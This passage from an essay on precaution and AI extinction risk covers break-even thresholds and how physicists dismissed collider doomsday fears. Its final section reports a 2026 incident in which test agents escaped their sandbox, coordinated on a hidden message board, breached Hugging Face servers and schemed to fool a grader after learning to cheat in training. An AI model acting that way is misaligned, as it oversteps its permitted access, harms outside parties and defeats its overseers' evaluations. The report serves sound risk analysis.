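| | Nobody can quantify it | Nothing like it has happened | Nobody can say how it would happen | It is far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | No | No | Yes, unless other evidence makes it plausible | No |
| Thierer | Yes | Only on his strictest wording | Yes | Yes |
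| Posner | No, though it makes his cost-benefit analysis harder | No | Probably | No, but it counts for less |
| Goklany | Lowers its priority | Only if it makes the threat less certain | Lowers its priority | Lowers its priority |
| Gardiner | No | No | Probably, since the threat must be realistic | No |

Human extinction caused by AI is unprecedented, its probability is unquantified, and people disagree about whether it is distant. None of this disqualifies it under Sunstein's, Posner's or Gardiner's version of the exception. A critic who accepts one of these versions but denies that AI extinction is plausible enough needs to argue that the proposed mechanisms are missing a step or include one that couldn't happen.

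### Why there has to be a threshold

If any imaginable catastrophe could trigger the exception, an equally imaginable one could cancel it. For example, advanced AI might kill everyone, but restricting it might make a cure come too late. The philosopher Neil Manson argued more generally in "Formulating the Precautionary Principle" (2002) that a rule triggered by mere possibility can require both a precaution and its opposite.

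Pascal's argument for believing in God has the same weakness. He thought even a small chance of an infinite reward made belief worthwhile, but one can also imagine a god who rewards only unbelievers.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule with no plausibility threshold, proposed by Martin Peterson in 2003. Under this rule, decision-makers reject any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. For AI, this would presumably rule out every option, including doing nothing, since nobody can show that any of them has exactly zero chance of catastrophe.

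In *Probability Neglect* (2002), Sunstein adds that government agencies, like individuals, can overlook how likely a danger is and spend a great deal for little or no gain. Extinction is so frightening that it could easily lead them to do this, and a plausibility threshold guards against that mistake.

Daniel Steel proposes a way to choose the threshold that isn't arbitrary. According to the Encyclopedia, he would pick a safety target and then use the least demanding standard of evidence at which the rule gives consistent advice, meaning that it doesn't also forbid the precaution it recommends. If the standard is that someone can imagine the catastrophe, the rule contradicts itself, as Manson's argument shows. If the standard is that scientists find the mechanism credible, the rule can consistently require companies to test their models, because nobody has a credible account of how testing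 could end the world. It can't so easily recommend a worldwide ban that governments enforce by threatening war, because everyone knows how a war between nuclear powers could become a catastrophe. Steel's method therefore produces different thresholds for different precautions.

### What makes a threat realistic

Gardiner requires threats to be realistic "in some adequate sense", in the Encyclopedia's words. This rules out the sterilizing paint but doesn't help much with harder cases.

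The philosopher David Resnik is more specific. He thinks people should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible, and that a plausible threat needs scientific arguments in its favor, such as that it fits with what scientists already know, explains things they have observed, or resembles something that has happened before. He also says that a threat can be plausible even if we think it is extremely unlikely. For example, meteorites do hit houses, so it is plausible that one will hit yours tonight, but you would be foolish to sleep somewhere else because of it.

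Resnik's distinction is useful because calling a scenario "speculative" can mean either that it is implausible given what scientists know or that it is unlikely. A plausible scenario might still be too unlikely to justify spending much money.

The US Council on Environmental Quality once required federal agencies to analyze the worst case, and indicate how probable it was, when they couldn't get important information about a project's effects. An agency reviewing an oil port, for example, described what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo. Agencies resented the time and money this took. The council withdrew the requirement in 1986. Its new rule still covered low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on pure conjecture.

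A federal appeals court still required worst-case analyses, including one for a proposed ski resort that might harm a herd of mule deer. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed it, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act doesn't require such an analysis. A law journal article, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, points out that only about five weeks earlier, the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* had hit a reef in Alaska and spilled over ten million gallons of oil, more than the containment and cleanup efforts could handle.

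The spill shows that worst cases happen, but it does little to support the old requirement. Oil tankers had run aground before in well-understood ways, so a major spill would easily have met the new standard of credible evidence. The old requirement had no such standard, and an official looking for the worst case can always imagine something worse. The 1986 wording would also suit AI fairly well, since it requires evidence for the scenario but not a high probability.

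### A standard that rises with the cost

Sunstein asks for more proof the more burdensome a precaution is. He requires little evidence for a precaution that imposes a small burden, but for a very burdensome one he wants a "demonstrable probability (and a not-so-low one)". People reason the same way in ordinary life when they check the kitchen after smelling faint smoke but don't soak the whole house with water.

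This sliding standard limits his use of maximin. A catastrophe with an unknown probability can justify cheap or moderately expensive precautions, but it can't justify the most expensive ones because, by definition, nobody can demonstrate its probability. This is consistent with his conclusion about AI.

Alan Randall, the economist who criticized Sunstein's paralysis argument, has a similar scheme, in which the evidence, the size of the threat and the strength of the remedy all vary together. He adds that officials should accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce better evidence. For example, a rule that makes companies report accidents would need less evidence than a ban costing the same amount, because the reports would help officials judge whether a ban was necessary.

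Break-even analysis turns the sliding standard into numbers. A measure that removes only part of a risk has a higher break-even probability than one that removes all of it at the same cost. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and C the precaution's cost. The expected benefit of the precaution is p × r × L. It equals the cost when

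p = C / (r × L).

Suppose human extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of eight billion people, and a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. Then r × L is $800 trillion. A $10 billion precaution breaks even if the probability of extinction is about 1 in 80,000, and a $10 trillion precaution breaks even at 1.25 percent. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand should support the cheaper precaution and oppose the more expensive one.

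People arguing about these calculations usually focus on p and L, but r matters just as much and often has the least evidence behind it. The next table keeps the loss at $8,000 trillion.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even for a $10 billion precaution | Break-even for a $10 trillion precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 in 80,000 | 1.25 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 in 8,000 | 12.5 percent |
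| 0.1 percent | 1 in 800 | Never worth it |

The formula gives 125 percent in the bottom right cell. At this value of L, a $10 trillion precaution that removes a thousandth of the risk would cost more than its expected benefit, even if extinction were certain without it.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

As L grows, the break-even probability approaches zero. The $8,000 trillion figure counts only people alive today. Including everyone who might live in the future could easily make the loss a million times larger. The $10 trillion precaution would then break even at 1 in 80 million and the $10 billion precaution at 1 in 80 billion. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, so almost any story about extinction would seem to justify almost any expense.

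Some philosophers more or less accept this. The Encyclopedia cites Anton Petrenko and Dan McArthur for the view that probability becomes almost irrelevant when a harm is large enough, as long as the harm is scientifically plausible. Economists have had a similar debate about climate change. Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of unlimited damage can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, and William Nordhaus replied that people who accepted this would probably "drown in a sea of anxiety".

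One way to avoid the problem is to cap the loss. Regulators base the value of a statistical life on what people would give up for safety, and people can't give up more than they have. Even $8,000 trillion is more than 60 years of the world's output. A cap keeps the break-even probability from shrinking indefinitely, but it also gives little or no weight to most future generations, which many people think is wrong.

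Another way is to ignore probabilities below some minimum. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that defenders of the principle who accept any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods seem to have to say either that some differences in catastrophic risk are too small to matter or that risks below a threshold don't count. But a government that ignores every small risk can end up accepting a large total risk, a difficulty Vredenburgh raised about judging AI models one release at a time.

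The most convincing reply goes back to Manson's argument. If the figure of 1 in 80 million is made up, an opponent can make up an equally small probability that the precaution itself causes extinction, and neither number should affect the decision. Evidence can justify giving one probability more weight than the other. When astronomers say that an asteroid has a 1 in 80 million chance of hitting the Earth, they rely on measurements of its path, and nobody has comparable evidence that building a telescope to watch it would end the world. A very small probability can therefore deserve attention if people have good grounds for it. This reply doesn't require a cap on the value of the future or a fixed minimum probability, but people still have to judge how good the evidence is.

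The problem of tiny probabilities may not matter much for AI, because most of the experts who worry about extinction don't think its probability is tiny. An argument based on a 1 percent chance doesn't need the loss to be astronomically large, so it is a mistake to call it Pascal's wager. The problem does matter if the true probability is closer to one in many millions, or if someone answers every doubt about the probability by pointing to the size of the loss.

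### Whether a nontrivial risk is enough

Tokson thinks a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophic harm is enough to justify maximin. He notes that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without having precise probabilities.

He is right that we don't need a precise number if the probability is clearly above break-even. But "nontrivial" doesn't specify what to compare the probability with. Most people would call a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction nontrivial, yet in the example it justifies the $10 billion precaution but not the $10 trillion one.

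Tokson's evidence shows that extinction is plausible better than it shows how likely it is. His precedents for the three steps of a loss-of-control scenario are the kind of support that Resnik counts in favor of a threat's plausibility. Tokson then suggests estimating a probability for each step and multiplying, but two people who accept all of his precedents could get very different results. If one gives each step a 10 percent chance, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, the result is one in a thousand. If the other gives each step 1 percent, it is one in a million, which is too low for either precaution.

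He also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. If that figure is accurate, even the $10 trillion precaution is easily worth its cost without appealing to maximin. The precedents don't provide another estimate to use if the figure is wrong.

His proposal is fairly modest, though. He called California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of frontier AI models, a small step in the right direction. He also accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms it prevents. That concession brings his position close to Sunstein's sliding standard. A nontrivial risk is enough to justify inexpensive safety requirements, but halting AI development would need a stronger argument than he gives.

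### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto treats the threshold as a choice between the mistake of blocking an innovation that would have been harmless and the mistake of allowing one that turns out to be harmful. On this account, regulators who follow the weak precautionary principle should count all the losses from wrongly allowing an innovation. Those who follow the weak innovation principle, a counterpart that industry groups promoted in Europe, should count all the losses from wrongly blocking one. Kaivanto argues that a regulator can follow both principles.

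The decision depends on the expected cost of blocking the innovation (the chance that it is harmless times the cost of wrongly blocking it) divided by the expected cost of allowing it (the chance that it is harmful times the cost of wrongly allowing it). Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of harm, wrongly blocking the innovation costs $1 trillion, and wrongly allowing it costs $1,000 trillion. The ratio is (0.99 × 1) / (0.01 × 1,000), or about 0.1, so the regulator should block the innovation unless it gets evidence at least ten times as likely to appear if the innovation is harmless as if it is harmful.

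The regulator's best course now depends on whether science can provide such evidence. If a good test exists, the regulator can monitor the innovation while waiting for the result, which Kaivanto calls an amber light. If the best test can't produce evidence stronger than two to one, no result would change the decision, so the regulator should block the innovation immediately, which is a red light. When the ratio is very high, the same reasoning leads to a green light.

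Poor science therefore pushes regulators toward extremes, and a small disagreement about the ratio can lead to opposite policies. If science can't distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones at all, the light is red whenever the ratio is below one and green whenever it is above. Someone who agrees with all the costs in the example but puts the chance of harm at one in a million gets a ratio of about 1,000 and a green light. Kaivanto uses this to explain why people who distrust the science of AI risk split into those who want to shut AI development down and those who want to remove every restriction.

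Kaivanto also rejects a fixed minimum probability below which regulators can ignore a danger. Any such minimum has to depend on how bad it would be to block a harmless innovation or allow a harmful one, on how well science can tell the two apart, and on how willing the regulator is to be surprised. It also depends on the precaution being considered, because wrongly blocking a product everywhere does more harm than wrongly limiting it to a small trial. If the precaution would create a danger of its own, that makes a red light less likely.

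This approach works only if the possible losses are finite. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it produces a red light, and if the lost benefits of AI are infinitely valuable, any chance of losing them produces a green one. Kaivanto finds infinite values behind the strong versions of both principles, which is why those versions can't be reconciled. Excluding infinite values doesn't settle how large the finite ones should be, and Kaivanto expects opposing interest groups to dispute every number in the formula.

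The analysis works best for AI products with a known use, such as medical devices. Regulators can test these in a "sandbox", a supervised trial that limits how many people a mistake can hurt. Kaivanto doesn't think the method extends to foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind frontier AI. People can use them for so many purposes, good and bad, that nobody can list every possible intervention or estimate how bad the mistakes would be.

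## How physicists ruled out disaster at particle colliders, and whether AI can be dismissed the same way

Particle physicists have twice had to answer the charge that a new machine might destroy the Earth. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). In 2008, the European laboratory CERN was finishing the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Nothing like the feared disasters had ever happened, just as AI has never caused human extinction. The laboratories switched both machines on, and no disaster followed.

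Physicists took speculative stories about colliders ending the world seriously enough to write long papers refuting them. The precedent therefore doesn't show that people can safely ignore such stories, as a skeptic about AI risk might conclude. Whether AI risk can be dismissed the same way depends on what the physicists argued.

### The feared events

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces the RHIC controversy to a letter in *Scientific American*, whose author worried that the collider might create a black hole. The magazine printed a reply by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. Wilczek thought a black hole wasn't credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collider would make a strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". Reporters started asking questions anyway, and before the end of the month Brookhaven's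 director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

Ordinary atomic nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains many quarks of a third kind, strange quarks. Some theorists have speculated that such matter is more stable than ordinary matter. If so, a strangelet with a negative charge could attract positively charged nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball about 100 meters across.

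The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of lower-energy space. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The third fear was that a collision would create a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and swallow it.

### Why they thought RHIC was safe

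The Brookhaven panel relied mainly on theory. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be far too weak to form a black hole. They wrote that strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, would be dangerous only if four conditions all held: strange matter was stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted a while, the stable lumps were negatively charged, and a collision between heavy nuclei could make one. They gave reasons to doubt each of these. For example, such collisions are extremely hot, and small lumps should fall apart.

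Physicists also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. By one estimate, about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for a resulting bubble of new vacuum to have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would start vacuum decay.

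To assess the risk from strangelets, the panel looked at the Moon, which has no atmosphere to protect it. Iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times. If any of those collisions had left a dangerous strangelet there, the Moon would now be strange matter.

The argument from the Moon has a gap, which Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to close in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out moving slowly. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, any strangelet it produces would fly forward at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it stopped. The Moon could therefore have survived even if slow strangelets from RHIC were deadly.

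Dar and colleagues considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, then consume the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which implies that a single RHIC collision has less than a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. RHIC would make 20 billion collisions a year, so the yearly chance of disaster would be below 1 in 500 million.

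This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decays after a fraction of a second would disappear long before it reached a star, but one made in the collider on Long Island might have time to start a disaster. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found other ways the limits could fail, though none weakened the theoretical case against a disaster. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that the evidence from the Moon and the stars could fail under unlikely enough assumptions, but replied that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and that theory alone ruled out a disaster.

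### Three defenses against black holes

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), what physicists had said about black holes in 1999 turned out to be "substantially mistaken". Newer theories suggested that space might have extra dimensions, in which case the LHC could perhaps produce microscopic black holes after all. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation. Nearly all physicists believe in Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it directly, and a few papers questioned whether it always happens.

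CERN's next answer therefore didn't depend on it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- The black holes should decay. Quantum mechanics implies that something made by colliding ordinary particles can turn back into ordinary particles.
- If they didn't decay, most would start with an electric charge. The Earth would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and the Earth is still here. They could lose their charge, but only by a process so similar to Hawking radiation that it probably wouldn't work if Hawking radiation didn't.
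- If they were somehow both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

The third argument takes up most of the paper. In the theories with extra dimensions, gravity becomes much stronger below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometers, a black hole trapped in the Earth wouldn't grow significantly before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometers, black holes made by cosmic rays would have been trapped in extremely dense stars called white dwarfs and destroyed them, but white dwarfs have lasted for a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so the argument covers every possible distance. Giddings and Mangano also made pessimistic assumptions throughout, assuming the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

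CERN's official safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), drew on this work. Ellis and colleagues estimated that cosmic-ray collisions had already amounted to about 100,000 complete LHC programs on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. They also had new evidence about strangelets from years of collisions at RHIC. Those collisions reached temperatures of over a trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of finding a strangelet in them to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. They expected the LHC to be even less likely to produce a strangelet.

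Physicists have continued these reviews. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeats the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### How small a risk has to be

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That conclusion is wrong even if their limit on the risk is correct. If the yearly chance of disaster were exactly 1 in 500 million, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63 percent.

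Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out this mistake and a more important one. Nobody had multiplied the limits, which sounded tiny, by the number of people who would die. Kent used a world population of 6 billion. The table applies his method to the limits for RHIC's planned ten years.

| Source of the limit | Highest chance of disaster | Expected deaths at that chance |
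|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Supernova rate, main limit | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernova rate, if the Earth is destroyed slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

Kent argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so a risk limit that allows 120 expected deaths can't be reassuring by itself. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". A later version omitted the phrase after Kent criticized it.

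He also compared the limits with British policy on nuclear waste, which requires operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below one in a million a year, even when an accident would kill only a few people. To be equally careful with 6 billion lives, a laboratory would have to keep the risk of catastrophe well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count too.

None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. The limits are upper bounds on the risk, and Kent wrote that if current theory is correct, the true risk is exactly zero. He argued that the survival of the Moon and stars couldn't establish that RHIC was safe without help from theory. I think the table shows he was right, though his stricter thresholds are harder to defend. He conceded that a full accounting of the benefits might make even 10⁻¹⁵ too strict.

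Posner did try to count the benefits, and Johnson reports that Posner's cost-benefit analysis found RHIC was probably not worth the risk. Any such analysis depends heavily on the probability it uses. At Posner's price of $600 trillion for human extinction, the probability limits in the table correspond to expected losses from $12,000 to $6 billion, while a physicist who trusts the theory would put the loss at zero.

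### Whether survival is evidence

A subtler problem with the cosmic-ray argument is that even if disasters destroyed most planets, anyone considering the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

They looked for evidence without this bias. For strangelets and black holes, they could use the survival of other planets, since we would still be here to notice if Mars had collapsed. Vacuum decay would kill observers as soon as they could see it, so they used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of these kinds happen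 at most about once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to cause a disaster, and so put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion a year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's age is not evidence of how rare catastrophes are if they only strike planets that already exist, because a late planet then has the same chance of lasting as an early one. Asteroids and strangelets do only strike existing planets, but vacuum decay would also stop planets from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument mainly for vacuum decay. Kent's stronger objection is that, on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, natural collisions are only about ten times more likely to cause a disaster than the collider's, which would raise the limit on the collider's risk to one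 in 10 billion a year.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that affects every very small estimate. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the argument's being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

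Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. The total is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten in every thousand medical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get. Physicists make mistakes too, even when they know lives are at stake. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

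Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the formula implies that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below about 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a number that low, and that CERN's report shouldn't settle the question.

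This seems too hard on CERN. A flaw in one of the three arguments about black holes would leave the other two, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The chance of disaster given a flaw could easily be very small if "flawed" means that any part of the case fails, and a flaw is much less likely if it means that every part fails. Ord and colleagues say that independent arguments reduce the problem, but these three share some physics, so they aren't fully independent.

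They add that their reasoning doesn't mean we should avoid dropping a pencil. As with other made-up dangers, the risk of dropping it and the risk of not dropping it cancel out.

The formula matters for AI because it limits how confident a skeptic can be. A skeptic might calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that AI causes human extinction, but admit a 10 percent chance that the reasoning is flawed and a 1 percent chance of extinction if it is. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and the original calculation hardly affects it. The formula also limits how confident someone can be that AI will cause extinction, because a possible flaw lowers a very high estimate. It makes little difference to an estimate like 10 percent.

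### What the courts did

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries, but by late 2009 no court had ruled on whether it was safe. Johnson reports that a Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity there under a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt in a short email that gave no reasons. A German case had failed and was on appeal. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, who had written the letter to *Scientific American*, sued with another plaintiff in federal court to make the American government prepare an environmental impact statement. The judge found that the government's share in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction, but she wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists".

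Courts can sometimes stop an activity before it hurts anyone. In a 1946 case, a railroad asked a court to stop a coal mine from removing the pillars that held up the ground near the railroad's tracks. Similar numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused to stop the mine, partly because he thought a fatal landslide would require an unlikely coincidence, but the appeals court reversed his decision.

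A judge in the LHC case would have had trouble finding a neutral expert, because physicists' careers depended on colliders. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that Brookhaven's director chose the RHIC panel, and that a delay at RHIC could have helped its rival CERN. Four of the five physicists who wrote CERN's 2008 report worked in CERN's theory division. The physicist Francesco Calogero complained that most colleagues he talked to cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Johnson proposes that judges who can't assess the physics should consider how likely it is that the theory is defective, the work contains mistakes or the scientists are biased.

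### Comparing AI with the colliders

AI has no equivalent of cosmic rays. Frontier AI models don't occur in nature, so we have no evidence like the Moon's survival of cosmic-ray collisions. Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit doesn't generally cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology. Their list of natural catastrophes does include an attack by "a hostile space-colonizing robot race", so the limit offers some reassurance about machines built by other civilizations, but not about the ones we build.

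The nearest thing to a precedent for AI is that people have used many models without going extinct. This is good evidence that those models don't cause extinction, but weaker evidence about more capable ones. The Brookhaven panel could show that earlier colliders had already exceeded RHIC's energy in collisions between single particles, but AI developers usually build a new model to go beyond what earlier models could do.

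AI also lacks a settled theory. Physicists didn't fully understand strange matter, but they had well-tested laws that any disaster would have to break, and they relied on those laws only where the margin of safety was enormous. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a more capable AI system will do. Physicists also changed their minds about black holes within a few years, which suggests some caution because their science is far more mature.

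Independent review was the weakest part of the collider precedent, and AI companies that assess their own models have a similar conflict of interest. But the physicists published their reasoning, and much of it concerned the Moon and stars, so Kent could check it from Cambridge and get a misleading claim withdrawn. Outsiders can't check a company's claims about an unreleased model this way unless the company gives them access.

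Experts disagree far more about AI than about colliders. Kent and Posner criticized how physicists handled the collider risk, but Kent acknowledged that specialists found the theoretical case convincing. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38 percent, is 380 times the weakest of the ten-year limits for RHIC. The comparison is rough because the AI estimate is a guess and the RHIC figure is an upper limit. Still, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) seems right that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

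AI compares favorably with the LHC on benefits. The LHC cost roughly $10 billion and was built to learn about nature, with no practical use in mind. AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, so it could justify a risk that no physics experiment would.

The collider precedent therefore supports dismissing a speculative catastrophe only after someone has given good reasons to think it won't happen. Wilczek called strangelets speculative, but his panel still went through the four conditions one by one.

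A skeptic could reply that the physicists relied mostly on theory, and that human extinction from AI also has no believable mechanism. That would be a fair use of the precedent if the skeptic, like the physicists, set out the steps a disaster would need and gave strong evidence that at least one of them fails. Narayanan and Kapoor attempt something like this by arguing that organizations will catch unreliable systems early. But their argument depends on how companies and governments will behave, which is much harder to predict than how a black hole would behave inside a white dwarf.

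The lack of such a safety argument doesn't show that AI is dangerous or that its developers should have to meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. They can still argue that the benefits are worth the risk. But as Kent said of RHIC, that argument can't show that the risk is negligible.

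## What evidence would make AI risk credible to skeptics, and what has been found

Nobody can rule out an AI catastrophe the way physicists ruled out strangelets, but many skeptics think the people who fear one should produce evidence first. That demand is reasonable as long as some attainable evidence would satisfy it. Skeptics have had much more evidence to judge since July 2026, when three organizations discovered that AI models taking hacking tests had targeted real people and companies.

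### What skeptics ask for

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the clearest request for evidence. It calls for a close look at "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes", meaning the mechanism by which AI would cause a catastrophe. Its two writers have spent much of their careers separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic claims, and in their experience new risks usually resemble old ones once somebody works through the steps. They also argue that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and that every well-known incident came from a test, so harm outside the laboratory would presumably persuade them more. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar demand when they object to restrictions based on harms that nobody has demonstrated.

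Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented OpenAI's incident. She thinks talk of AI autonomy suits OpenAI because it excuses the company's carelessness and makes the product look powerful. Khlaaf doesn't list what would persuade her, but her complaint implies that the harm would have to occur despite ordinary precautions and that the evidence would have to come from someone other than the company.

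Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build a track record at forecasting extinction, but they still support forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Someone whose warnings about nearer events kept coming true would at least have shown that she understands the technology.

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that a sudden AI takeover is unlikely for now because AI systems are far more capable than they are reliable. His argument would weaken if these systems began to complete long, difficult projects reliably.

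### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its products. It was relying on a sealed test environment to keep the agents off the internet.

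The agents got out anyway, reaching the internet on July 8, according to OpenAI. Between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: two employees of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had set up a shared message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As the attack gathered pace, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90 percent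 of them quickly took part.

The agents first looked for a way to cheat because they couldn't solve some tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22 percent of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers, but inferred from a paper about the test that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They then spent days on schemes to fool the grader, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked.

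They were trying to fool a grader that didn't exist. OpenAI wasn't checking their records that way, and they could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' motives using the reasoning that models write out as they work, which may not be a complete account of what drives a model. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 cited getting information about the grader, or access to it, as a reason, and 66 cited getting hold of shared infrastructure or credentials. An AI system sorted the reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully.

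Most of the sampled agents sought access they had no permission to have, apparently because it might help them pass a test. Skeptics often treat the paperclip story as a philosopher's invention, but these agents did a small version of what the AI in that story does when it seizes resources, though nothing on the scale of taking over power stations.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring, somewhat cautiously, what it could do. This is good evidence against malice. But Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that people who fear extinction have long argued that an AI could kill everyone without malice, so its absence doesn't weaken their argument.

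OpenAI's investigation also found a likely cause in the models' training. Agents in training sometimes earned rewards by cheating, which made them more likely to cheat again. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident.

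This meets part of Breakthrough Journal's demand for a mechanism. Developers can unintentionally produce a model that ignores its instructions, and OpenAI has described how this happened. Breakthrough Journal accepts roughly this account, but sees little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition" and concludes that the risks are serious but familiar. It may well be right about volition, but a system that learned to cheat because cheating was rewarded is hard to control whether or not it has volition.

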